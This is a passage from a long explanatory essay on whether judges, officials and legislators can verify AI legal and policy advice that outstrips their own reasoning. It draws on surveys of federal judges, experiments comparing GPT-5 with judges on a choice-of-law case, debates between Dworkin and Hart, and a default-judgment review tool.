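# Can humans check AI advice in courts, legislatures and administration when the AI reasons better than they do?

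## AI advice in public decisions, and what it means to check it

Courts, government agencies and legislatures increasingly take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write documents. A system acts as an *AI adviser* when its output informs a public decision that a person or group of people formally makes. The *reviewer* is the judge, clerk, official or legislator who must accept, change or reject the advice. On some legal tasks, AI systems already do better than the people they advise. Can reviewers tell whether advice is right when they could not have worked out the reasoning themselves?

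Court attorneys in Riverside County, California, have been testing an AI tool from the company Learned Hand, mainly to draft research memos that help judges decide cases, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Suppose one such memo concerns a son and daughter who disagree about whether their late mother validly changed the family trust. The memo cites fourteen cases, reconciles two lines of authority that seem to conflict, and concludes in the daughter's favor. The judge checks three of the cases and finds them real and relevant. She follows the argument and finds it convincing. But she still cannot tell whether the memo is right, because she hears few trust disputes, would not have thought of the reconciling argument herself, and might have found a clever but wrong argument just as convincing.

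### Who decides, and who reviews the decision

A court decides a dispute on the evidence and arguments that the parties submit. The judge normally gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if a party appeals. An agency uses powers granted by statute to write general rules and apply them to particular people or firms. Senior officials review its drafts, and courts can strike down its final rules and decisions. A legislature decides by vote, and its members don't have to give reasons. Voters can check them, as can a second chamber where one exists and, in many countries, a court that can annul statutes.

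These arrangements affect who is likely to catch bad advice. In court, the natural critic is the losing party, who has good reason to look for flaws but first has to know what the judge read. Court policies in Riverside and Los Angeles counties require disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, and both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about tests on their cases. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that a judge may consult an AI as freely as another person and may have no duty to mention it. An appeal court would then see the ruling and its reasons but not the memo.

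An adviser supplies a conclusion, or material for one, that someone else is free to refuse. The person who decides performs the act that has legal effect, such as signing the order or casting the vote, and answers for it. Official positions firmly maintain this distinction. In guidance described in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an advisory committee to the New York courts allows judges to delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and tells them to validate its output independently. European judges declared in May 2025 that AI should never replace them. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), which reviews practice in several countries, finds no court system where AI has replaced judges.

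The line is less clear in a busy courthouse than in theory. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters they feared courts would treat an AI's tentative ruling as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". However, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that AI recommendations have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. Those recommendations are mostly risk assessments, and a judge may find a risk score easier to disregard than twelve pages of good legal prose. The review also separates the question of whether an AI predicts better than a judge from the question of how its recommendations affect the judge's decisions, and answering the first tells us little about the second.

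### How much AI advice public bodies take

The best figures concern US federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who answered, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft filed documents such as orders and opinions, and only 2.7% to edit them. AI was used to inform decisions by 4.5% of respondents and to make them by 1.8% (two judges).

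The survey's response rate was 22.3%, and judges with strong feelings about AI, for or against, may have been more likely to reply. It is unclear which way that would bias the results. The margin of error for the whole sample is about plus or minus nine percentage points, and only six appeals judges answered, too few to support claims about appeals courts. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool but also said they did not use AI in their work at all. The answers are now a year old. The 4.5% figure also seems low because legal research is presumably meant to inform decisions. Respondents probably reserved that answer for something closer to asking a tool how to rule.

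Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told The Washington Post that he feeds court filings into an AI tool to get a timeline of the case, which would take a law clerk up to an hour to prepare (Daniel Wu, *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, 2026). He sometimes asks it for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he may also have it draft the ruling after he has decided the outcome. Two other judges told Wu that they also decide before drafting. Deciding first keeps the draft from influencing the decision, but the timeline and the list of weaknesses can still influence it because the judge sees them beforehand.

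In administration, British officials who draft legislation use AI mostly to check and critique their drafts, according to *Cabinet Office*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026) covering the previous twelve months. The officials then review the AI's comments. Thomas-Symonds added that a lead human drafter stays responsible for the text and that scrutiny is Parliament's job. The US Department of Transportation plans to go further and have Google's Gemini model write draft regulations. Staff told ProPublica that the department aims to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House regulatory review in 30 days, where the work can now take months or years. Officials there apparently expect AI to do "80% to 90%" of the writing that legal and policy experts usually do, as Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government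 Plans*. The department has already drafted one unpublished aviation rule this way, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. If AI can produce a draft in minutes, nearly all the remaining human work is checking it.

AI use in legislatures is less well documented. Nick Smith (2026) told the House of Commons in *Legislative Drafting* that the office that helps individual members draft their own bills and amendments has access to Microsoft's Copilot, but that nobody records whether or when staff use it. Members take responsibility for the text by presenting it. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told Transformer for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that she regularly has language models summarise bills, and that she uploads draft provisions for review.

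### Direct and indirect checks

A *direct check* establishes that advice is right by examining its facts, sources and steps of reasoning. To check the trust memo this way, the judge would open every cited case, confirm that it exists and supports the point, and make sure that no later decision has overruled it. She would compare the memo's account of the facts with the file and work through the argument to see whether the conclusion follows. She would also look for what the memo leaves out, such as a contrary precedent or a letter that changes the meaning of the amendment. Ruling out an omission can take much longer than the few minutes needed to confirm a citation, because it may require redoing the research.

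Good design can make some of this checking easier. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with court attorneys and judges on a tool for cases in which the plaintiff asks to win because the defendant never responded. The tool compares the case with a fixed list of legal requirements and supports each recommendation with quotes and tables from the original filings, so that the user can verify it. Wu's judges described commercial research tools that similarly link to the laws and cases they cite. Links and quotes help a reviewer confirm what the tool found, but they help less with a document it overlooked, because the tool provides no link to that document or quote from it.

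An *indirect check* judges advice by signs other than its content. These include the adviser's *track record* (its measured accuracy on past questions whose answers became known independently), whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and what a rival adviser concludes. People often judge human experts this way, as a judge does when trusting a law clerk who has been in the job for three years. Shlomo Klapper, founder of the company Learned Hand, argued to CalMatters that a machine's advantage over humans is that it can be tested for bias. This seems right in principle, but the company had not published its results when CalMatters reported in May 2026, so judges outside the pilot had no record to consult beyond the founder's assurance.

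In practice, reviewers mix the two kinds of check, often without noticing. The judge who opened three of fourteen cases checked three citations directly and the other eleven indirectly, accepting those eleven because she found no errors in the three. This is weaker support than it seems, because if three of the fourteen citations were wrong and she chose her three at random, she would miss all the wrong ones about 45% of the time.

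### Four kinds of competence gap

The *competence gap* is the difference between what the AI can work out on a question and what the reviewer can work out or follow. It varies by task. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, reports that AI models made no mistakes applying the rules on which state's law governs a dispute, while human judges sometimes did. The size of the gap matters less for checking than what it consists of, and there are at least four possibilities.

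In the simplest case, an AI goes through more text than the reviewer has time to read. Rodriguez gave Wu the hypothetical example of an age discrimination case in which he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statement that appears discriminatory. The judge can check each statement the tool returns by turning to its page in the transcript. Tech Policy Press reported in *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that flagged problems in draft legislation of a kind that cost the state some €2 million by letting online casinos avoid tax. Officials did not have to trust the tool, because a tax lawyer can read a flagged clause and see whether the loophole is there.

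Advice can also be hard to check because it covers many fields. Advice on a permit for a chemical plant might draw on toxicology, hydrology, economics and administrative law, and no single official is an expert in all of these. Different specialists can still check each step, with a toxicologist checking the dose estimates and a lawyer checking the statute. But they may miss errors in how the parts fit together. If the advice uses "exposure" in one sense in the health analysis and in another in the legal analysis, each specialist can approve their own part without noticing the inconsistency.

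The problem becomes more serious when an AI's chain of reasoning is too long for the reviewer to keep in mind or too subtle for them to follow. Suppose a reviewer can be 99% sure of each step, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that the whole chain is sound is about 67% after 40 steps and about 13% after 200, even though the reviewer could inspect every step. Subtlety is worse, because the reviewer may be unable to judge a decisive step, such as the claim that two apparently conflicting precedents rest on one principle. Breaking that step into smaller ones helps only if the reviewer can judge those, which is not guaranteed.

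A reviewer can question the AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a US Supreme Court case he had argued, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. Unikowsky thought it would make an above-average advocate, though it sometimes missed the point of a question. This ability should not much reassure the judge with the trust memo, because a good advocate can answer hard questions for either side, including the side that ought to lose.

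The fourth possibility is that the AI is better at weighing values, such as liberty against public safety in a bail decision, or a species of fish against a town's water supply. Everyone can agree on what an error would be in the other three gaps, even if they cannot find one, but they may not agree here. "Better" could mean more consistent from case to case, closer to what most people would think fair, closer to what the reviewer would conclude after long reflection, or closer to a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. *Judge AI* (2026) found that a language model adhered to the law more strictly than human judges did, but this is an improvement only on some views of what judges are for.

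Human judges don't provide a clear benchmark either. When people decide whether conduct was "reasonable", the considerations they take into account and the weight they give each one are "largely unknowable", according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). A reviewer can check that the AI's advice considered the water supply, for example, but to check that it gave the water supply the right weight, the reviewer needs a view of what that weight is, and the AI was supposed to improve on the reviewer's own view.

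### Three degrees of difficulty

People who call AI advice uncheckable can mean different things, but often they mean that it is hard to check in the time available. One federal judge who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues carries between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at once, and wrote that judges would probably miss invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel spotted them. Looking up a case is about the easiest direct check there is. The pressure on judges' time is also growing. The Decoder reported in *The AI justice gap solution* that an AI-text detector flagged 18% of a sample of federal complaints from early 2026, compared with one document in 800 from before 2023, and that cases with lawyers now generate 23% more docket entries each. More staff, fewer cases or better tools would relieve this kind of difficulty. Most of the uses that judges report today, such as timelines,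 summaries and legal research, seem to be hard to check in this way.

Advice can also be impossible for a particular reviewer to check. A generalist judge given a month and no other work might still be unable to evaluate a statistical model of voting patterns that a statistician could evaluate in a day. The remedy is to bring in someone who can check it, and courts have long used appointed experts and specialist tribunals for this. But the judge must then decide whether to believe the statistician, which is again an indirect check.

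Finally, some advice may be impossible for *any* human to check directly. Something similar happened in mathematics in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that worked through well over a thousand configurations, more than anyone would verify by hand. Other mathematicians could at least examine the program and run it again, because they agreed on what a correct proof was. But if an AI used patterns in millions of records to forecast how a new benefit rule will change behaviour over twenty years, there might be no steps that a person could follow and no agreed procedure for rerunning them. There is little sign that courts or agencies face much advice of this kind yet. If they do in future, more time and more experts will not help them check its content, and they will have to rely on indirect checks.

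A court that mistakes a shortage of clerks for a limit of the human mind will give up checks it could have made by hiring more clerks, and an agency that makes the opposite mistake will keep hiring reviewers who cannot help. Yet a reviewer may not know which problem she faces. The judge with the trust memo looked for an error and found none. This could be because the memo is right, because the error is in one of the eleven cases she did not open, or because it is in a step she is not equipped to judge. She could open the other eleven cases and ask a trusts specialist to read the argument. If the specialist finds a flaw, the judge will know that the memo contains an error and that a person can detect it. If the specialist finds none, she will have better grounds for confidence, but the memo could still contain a flaw that neither of them can recognise.

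## What makes a legal or policy judgment correct

A specialist who checks the trust memo for flaws needs to know what counts as a flaw. A misquoted case clearly does. But suppose the memo reconciles its two lines of authority with a principle that fits every decision but that no court has ever stated. Some lawyers would call this a mistake, and others good legal reasoning. A direct check compares advice with some idea of the right answer, and the questions public bodies face differ in whether they have a right answer and in what could reveal it.

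### Four ways to settle a question

Some legal and policy questions depend on facts that later become known, and some on rules that anyone can apply to agreed facts. Others depend on standards that require evaluation, such as "reasonable", or on a choice between values.

| What could settle it | Court | Agency | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that later come to light | Will this defendant miss the trial if released? | Will a pesticide kill bees at the approved dose? | How much will a fuel tax raise in its first year? |
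| A rule applied to agreed facts | Did the plaintiff sue within the two-year limit? | Does a family with this income qualify for a benefit? | Does this bill need a two-thirds majority? |
| A standard that calls for evaluation | Did a shop take reasonable care to clear up a spill? | Is a merger of two broadcasters in the public interest? | Is an official's misconduct grave enough for impeachment? |
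| A choice between values | Should a young offender's sentence favor punishment or rehabilitation? | How much more should households pay for electricity to save a rare fish? | Should spare money go to pensions or to schools? |

Later events can show whether a forecast was right. In New York, judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. *Judge AI* recounts a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that a machine-learning model predicted this risk much better than judges did, well enough that courts could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The evidence is incomplete, though, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Most states also tell judges to weigh several other factors, so even a perfect forecast of this risk would settle only part of the decision there.

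A rule fixes the outcome for anyone who knows the facts. Two careful clerks with the statute and the filing date can each work out in a minute whether a claim is late, and they should agree. Tax law combines far more rules, but everyone who applied them without mistakes would still reach the same result.

Standards are different because they may not have a single correct answer. Whether a shop cleared up a spill within a reasonable time depends partly on how long shops usually take and partly on how long they ought to take, and the law gives no formula for combining the two. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* surveyed 500 people and 26 AI models on 25 such quantities, none with a uniquely correct answer. When asked how many days the government could reasonably detain an immigrant in order to remove them from the country, people gave a median answer of 10 and the models gave a median of 90. Ninety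 days is also the period that US immigration law sets for carrying out a removal, so the models may have repeated that rule instead of judging what was reasonable. Their answer looks odd for that reason, but it is hard to call it wrong.

People who agree on every fact, including how much saving the fish would add to electricity bills, can still disagree about whether saving it is worth the cost, because their values differ.

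Most decisions combine several of these questions. Advice on a criminal sentence may apply a guideline range (a rule), rate the seriousness of the offense (a standard), predict whether the person will reoffend (a fact), and weigh punishment against rehabilitation (a value). A reviewer who confirms the range and looks up the prediction's track record may think she has checked the advice, but she has not checked how it rates seriousness or weighs the two aims, which is harder to do.

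### The car-accident experiment

To score judges, researchers need cases with a known answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, built one and gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. In the case, Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. An earlier judge had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

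The experimenters used a 2×2×2 design, with eight versions of the case that varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic. Half of the versions put the judge in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half used South Dakota, whose courts follow a looser standard and ask which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to be the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived at the time. The accident happened either in Kansas while both lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. To shift sympathy towards one party or the other, the experimenters changed details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs. A judge who followed the law, as the experimenters understood it, would respond to the court and the location and ignore the details meant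 to shift sympathy.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same documents word for word and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 gave the answer that the experimenters had fixed as correct in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between the two states would have. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and most of the older models tested scored between 75% and 92%.

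Two older models scored only 50%. One of them, GPT-4.1, applied the law of the shared home state every time, whichever court was supposed to be hearing the case, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. A reviewer who had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who had no clerks, no colleagues to consult and less than an hour. Posner and Saran also accept that the 200 runs are closer to asking one person the same question many times than to asking 200 judges. But these points can't fully account for a gap of 48 percentage points, and the more serious doubts concern the standard the judges were marked against.

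### Did the judges err or do justice?

The appendix to *Silicon Formalism* shows that 10 of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule followed it, compared with 22 of the 48 who had the South Dakota standard. So 26 of the 29 "wrong" answers came from judges applying the South Dakota standard, and it is doubtful that this standard had only one right answer.

The South Dakota test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a summary of the law written by a private body of lawyers and adopted by many state courts. *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* describes its central provision as a non-exclusive list of seven factors. In accident cases, courts are also to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centered. A comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to be the most significant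 state on the issue of damages. South Dakota's highest court applied the law of the shared home state in both of its decisions in the file, and Klerman and Spamann thought that the standard had more or less become a rule. Posner and Saran are not sure. One party's brief argued that those decisions involved events or injuries spread over several states, whereas Parker's accident and injuries were all in one. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the accident, the car rental, the hospital and the rehabilitation were all in Kansas, and called the argument from shared domicile "trivial" by comparison. On Posner and Saran's reading of the standard, this judge made no error.

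Both pairs of researchers acknowledge another problem with the design. The two courts' laws differ in both form (rule or standard) and content (place of accident or shared home). A judge who believes that local law should govern local accidents would score 100% in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, whether or not the standard was vague. In a 2023 summary of the experiment under the same title, Spamann and Klerman report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place of the accident instead, but only by 26 to 22.

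If every judge had followed the experimenters' reading, 46% would have applied Kansas law, which capped Parker's award at a third of her damages. Only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny full compensation to a badly injured woman, whether or not they found her sympathetic, and that an open-ended standard let them act on this. Judges elsewhere have felt the same way, and fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. The Kansas court did so in 2019, a year or two after the experiment, though because the cap infringed the right to a jury trial. The experiment's numbers are too small to establish that its judges were avoiding the cap, and Posner and Saran don't claim to have established it.

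The judges' written reasons help to separate mistakes from judgments. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that Parker and Rodgers did not share a home state, usually, it seems, because Rodgers had moved away after the accident. This is a plain legal error, because only where they lived at the time of the accident counts. The error was about as common among the judges whose ruling cut Parker's damages (5 of 9) as among those whose ruling preserved them (9 of 17), so it does not look like an excuse for avoiding the cap. The other 12 judges' decisions are easier to defend as reasonable uses of a vague standard. In Wyoming, both judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap said openly that they were relying on a public-policy exception to the rule.

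The 52% figure therefore counts together judges who erred and judges who may have done justice. GPT-5 still did better on the part that nobody disputes. An AI adviser that pointed out the date of Rodgers's move would have helped 14 judges, and each could have checked the date in the file in a minute.

### When the law and fairness pull apart

The car-accident judges seem to have ignored who deserved sympathy, but judges in an earlier experiment did not. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to decide an appeal, adapted from a real one, by a military leader convicted by an international tribunal of aiding war crimes. Half of the judges read a precedent that favored upholding the conviction, and half read one that favored overturning it. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the war and later worked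 for reconciliation, and the others read about one who publicly mocked the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ran this case 100 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, the reverse of what the judges had done. Law students in a later version of the experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model less rigid by telling it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that policy and morality properly influence rulings. They used a version of the case in which it had always upheld the conviction. It upheld the conviction again and used policy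 arguments to defend the existing law.

Posner and Saran lean towards calling the model a worse judge for this, because otherwise law students would have to be better judges than federal judges are. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. This argument seems somewhat weak, because students could be better than judges at one part of the job, such as setting aside a defendant's charm, and much worse at the job as a whole. However, the judges were entitled to give the precedent little weight, since it was persuasive and not binding. The weight they gave to the defendant's character is harder to defend, although *Judge AI* notes that remorse might arguably bear on what he had intended. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard exists for saying who decided better.

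Both experiments involved law that was at least somewhat open to argument. Sometimes the law is clear but the result is harsh, for example when a tenant loses her home because a payment arrived one day late. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) calls cases where law and justice conflict in this way "hard cases". A larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short case descriptions and collected about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer current, but GPT-5's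 perfect record in the car-accident case gives no sign that newer ones are more flexible.

For a reviewer, then, the instruction can matter as much as the reasoning. If an official asks an AI adviser whether the rules allow an eviction, the answer may be correct but leave out the consideration that would have changed the official's mind. Instructions affect people too, though apparently less drastically. In two studies by Katz (2025), with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy swayed participants less when they were told to go by the plain meaning of a law than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. A model may also not recognise that anything is missing. *AI and the Law*, an overview of related research, reports that people sometimes waive their contractual rights or share a loss when the other side is in real hardship, whereas GPT-4o almost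 never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct.

If a case has no single right answer, researchers have to measure something else. *AI and the Law* proposes accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Others use the average human decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. Because the correct sentence was unknown, the study used the judges' average as the benchmark. All the models came closer to it than the judges did, and the study suggests from this that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

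A model can recommend the average of the prison sentences judges would give and still be wrong. Suppose three judges give 5, 8 and 11 years and a model gives 8, which is exactly the average. If the just sentence is 5 years, the model is three years too high and one of the judges was right. Being close to the average shows that a sentence is typical, which has some value when courts are supposed to treat similar offenders alike. But it is evidence that the sentence is right only if the judges' errors mostly cancel out, and they won't if judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient.

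### Hercules and the question of right answers

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether difficult cases have right answers. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that in a developed legal system one side nearly always has a right to win, even when the law is so unclear that good lawyers can't agree which side it is. In his 1975 article *Hard Cases*, he imagined a superhuman judge named Hercules, who has unlimited time, learning and patience, and he developed the idea in *Law's Empire* (1986). Hercules reads every statute and precedent, works out the set of principles that best fits and morally justifies them, and applies those principles to the case before him.

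One of Dworkin's favorite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will, and nothing in the statute on wills disqualified murderers. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, so the judges found the answer even though no statute contained it. He also objected that if judges made new law in such cases, the losing party would unfairly lose under a rule that did not exist when they acted. He insisted that a case can have a right answer even if nobody can prove which answer is right.

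The main difficulty is that two judges with the powers of Hercules might disagree. More than one set of principles may fit the precedents well enough, and the judge must then decide on moral grounds which set best justifies them. A Hercules who cares most about liberty could choose a different set from one who cares most about equality. Dworkin accepted that real judges with different convictions will reach different conclusions, but he maintained that one of them is right. This commits him to the view that at least some contested moral questions have right answers, and many people who reject his theory of law do so because they doubt this.

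The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the law doesn't settle every case, because general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where their application is open. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it may not be settled whether it covers skateboards. The same problem arose in a recent American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and one of the appeal judges consulted AI models about it. An AI can report how people use a word, but Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that inferring ordinary meaning still takes discretionary decisions. On Hart's view, a judge deciding a case in the fringe has to make a choice, much as a legislator would on a small scale. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*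 that judges must deliver a judgment even when there is a gap in the law.

The legal realists, who were most active in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, went further. They claimed that judges' policy views and personal reactions often drive their decisions, which they then justify in legal terms. They also claimed that legal materials usually contain respectable arguments for both sides. Karl Llewellyn illustrated this second claim in 1950 with a list of maxims for interpreting statutes, each paired with another that points the opposite way. The war-crimes experiment supports the first claim. It gives much less support to the second, because a judge can ignore the law even when it gives a clear answer.

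Suppose the trust memo came from an AI that reasons far better than any lawyer, and that no human could have produced its reconciling argument or can refute it. If Dworkin is right, the AI may have discovered what the law already was, in which case the daughter was entitled to win before anyone knew it. But the reviewer still could not tell this AI from an equally skilled one with the wrong moral convictions. Dworkin's account of Hercules describes what a right answer would be but gives ordinary judges no test for recognising one.

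If Hart is right and the law does not settle this point, the AI has made a choice. It might be a very good one, based on an unusually accurate view of how it would affect other families and their trusts. But however skilled the AI is, the law would not require that answer, and the judge would need to decide whether to adopt it as her own. Posner seems to have had something like this in mind when he told his audience, about close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin".

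If the law is as indeterminate as the more radical realists believed, the memo can't be right or wrong as a statement of law. It could still be an accurate prediction of what an appeal court would decide. Such a prediction would be useful, and people could check it against later events.

These views differ much less in everyday cases than in difficult ones. Dworkin, Hart and most realists would agree that a claim filed a month after a clear deadline is late. A reviewer can't easily tell from the text whether a conclusion was found in the law or chosen, since lawyers and language models both tend to write as if the law compelled their conclusion. She could ask an AI adviser to mark where settled law ends and its own judgment begins. This would help, though Dworkin and Hart disagreed about where that boundary lies.

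### What a proof checker can do, and why law has none

Mathematicians can accept a result whose proof they don't understand if a proof checker such as Lean has verified it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The part of the program that does the testing is small, so experts can examine it closely. The test works the same way even if the proof is a million lines long or depends on an idea that hardly anyone understands. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a checker called Coq had verified a full proof of the four-color theorem, including the computer calculations that had troubled some mathematicians since 1976.

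If an AI writes the proof, a competence gap need not matter much. People have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, which can take some expertise, and that the checker is sound, but they don't have to follow the proof. The check is direct because it examines every step of the reasoning, but a machine performs it.

Parts of the law can be written as a computer program. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published a program covering much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which could work out from facts about birth and parentage whether someone was a citizen. But the Act also requires people who apply for naturalisation to be "of good character". A program can include this condition and record that an official believes an applicant meets it, but it can't work out from the facts of someone's life whether they are of good character unless someone first decides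 which facts count and how much.

In the car-accident case, if a programmer entered "South Dakota applies the law of the parties' shared home state" as an axiom, a checker could certify all 100 of GPT-5's South Dakota rulings. If the programmer entered the list of contacts instead, the checker could not certify any ruling until someone supplied weights for the contacts. The researchers disagree about which of these is South Dakota law, and a checker cannot settle that disagreement because it verifies only what follows from the premises it is given.

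A new consideration can defeat a legal argument that was sound until then, whereas adding an axiom never invalidates a mathematical proof that worked without it. The murderous grandson claimed under a valid will and met every condition in the statute, but he lost because of a principle that the statute did not mention. To certify a ruling, a checker would need a complete list of the exceptions that courts might recognise, and courts add to that list as new cases arise. The facts are also often in dispute, and no formal method can establish whether a witness is lying.

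Software can be tested more loosely, since a programmer can run code she doesn't understand and see whether it works. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that AI's success at programming doesn't carry over to legal interpretation, because people value code for what it does, while a ruling has to be justified by reasoning from legal sources. They also separate whether an AI gives stable answers from whether those answers measure the right thing. Surveying people who eat breakfast cereal about the temperature of the sun could give very stable results without showing how hot the sun is.

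Grimmelmann and colleagues found that AI interpretations failed on both counts, and that small changes in wording often flipped the result. A newer model, GPT-5, was stable in one case, giving the same rulings when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. But 200 consistent answers can't show that "most significant relationship" means shared home state.

Much the same is true of policy advice. A program could verify the arithmetic in a cost-benefit analysis of a new road-safety rule, and accident records could later show whether its forecast of lives saved was accurate. But neither check could show that the rule was worth adopting until someone decided how much to spend on saving a life.

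## How well reviewers catch an AI's errors

Much legal advice contains claims that a person can look up, although no program can certify a legal argument as Lean certifies a proof. Suppose an AI adviser reads a 55-page file and reports, citing page 2, that a debtor made her last payment on December 4, 2022. A reviewer might need several minutes to find that date but can confirm it in a few seconds. If reviewers often miss errors in claims this easy to check, they are unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

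### When checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer is quicker than finding it when the advice cites something that settles the matter, such as a page, a date or a column of figures. If the adviser reports that the file contains no sworn declaration, it has no page to cite, so the reviewer has to go through all 55 pages. A misdescribed source is between these two in difficulty. The cited case may exist and contain the quoted sentence, but the court may have been summarizing an argument that it then rejected. A reviewer who checks only that the sentence is there will miss the error.

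Experiments have given mixed results on whether people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that an account of how the AI reasoned often doesn't. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

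By this standard, a link to a source is a good explanation, as long as someone opens it. Reviewers have had reason to check the sources. According to Wu, researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that 17% to 33% of the answers from legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters contained mistakes. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

### The default-judgment study

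The best test of reviewers on legal work involves a tool that Worledge and colleagues built with the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The cases are suits by debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so usually no opposing lawyer looks for flaws. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, with about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

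The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students independently compared each file with the legal requirements, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority view counted as the right answer. In 4% of the cases the court should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old. In 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% it should have made the plaintiff correct technical errors. Part of the sample came from requests that the court could have rejected but did not, although six of them had defects serious enough to rule out judgment.

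For each requirement, the tool searches the file for relevant pages and has a language model (GPT-4.1) copy out the quotes and tables that matter. Ordinary software then looks for each passage in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with the remaining passages attached. This should keep invented quotations from reaching the reviewer. The search can still miss the right pages, because the model sees only four or ten per question, but the researchers say that such failures were rare in the cases they used for development.

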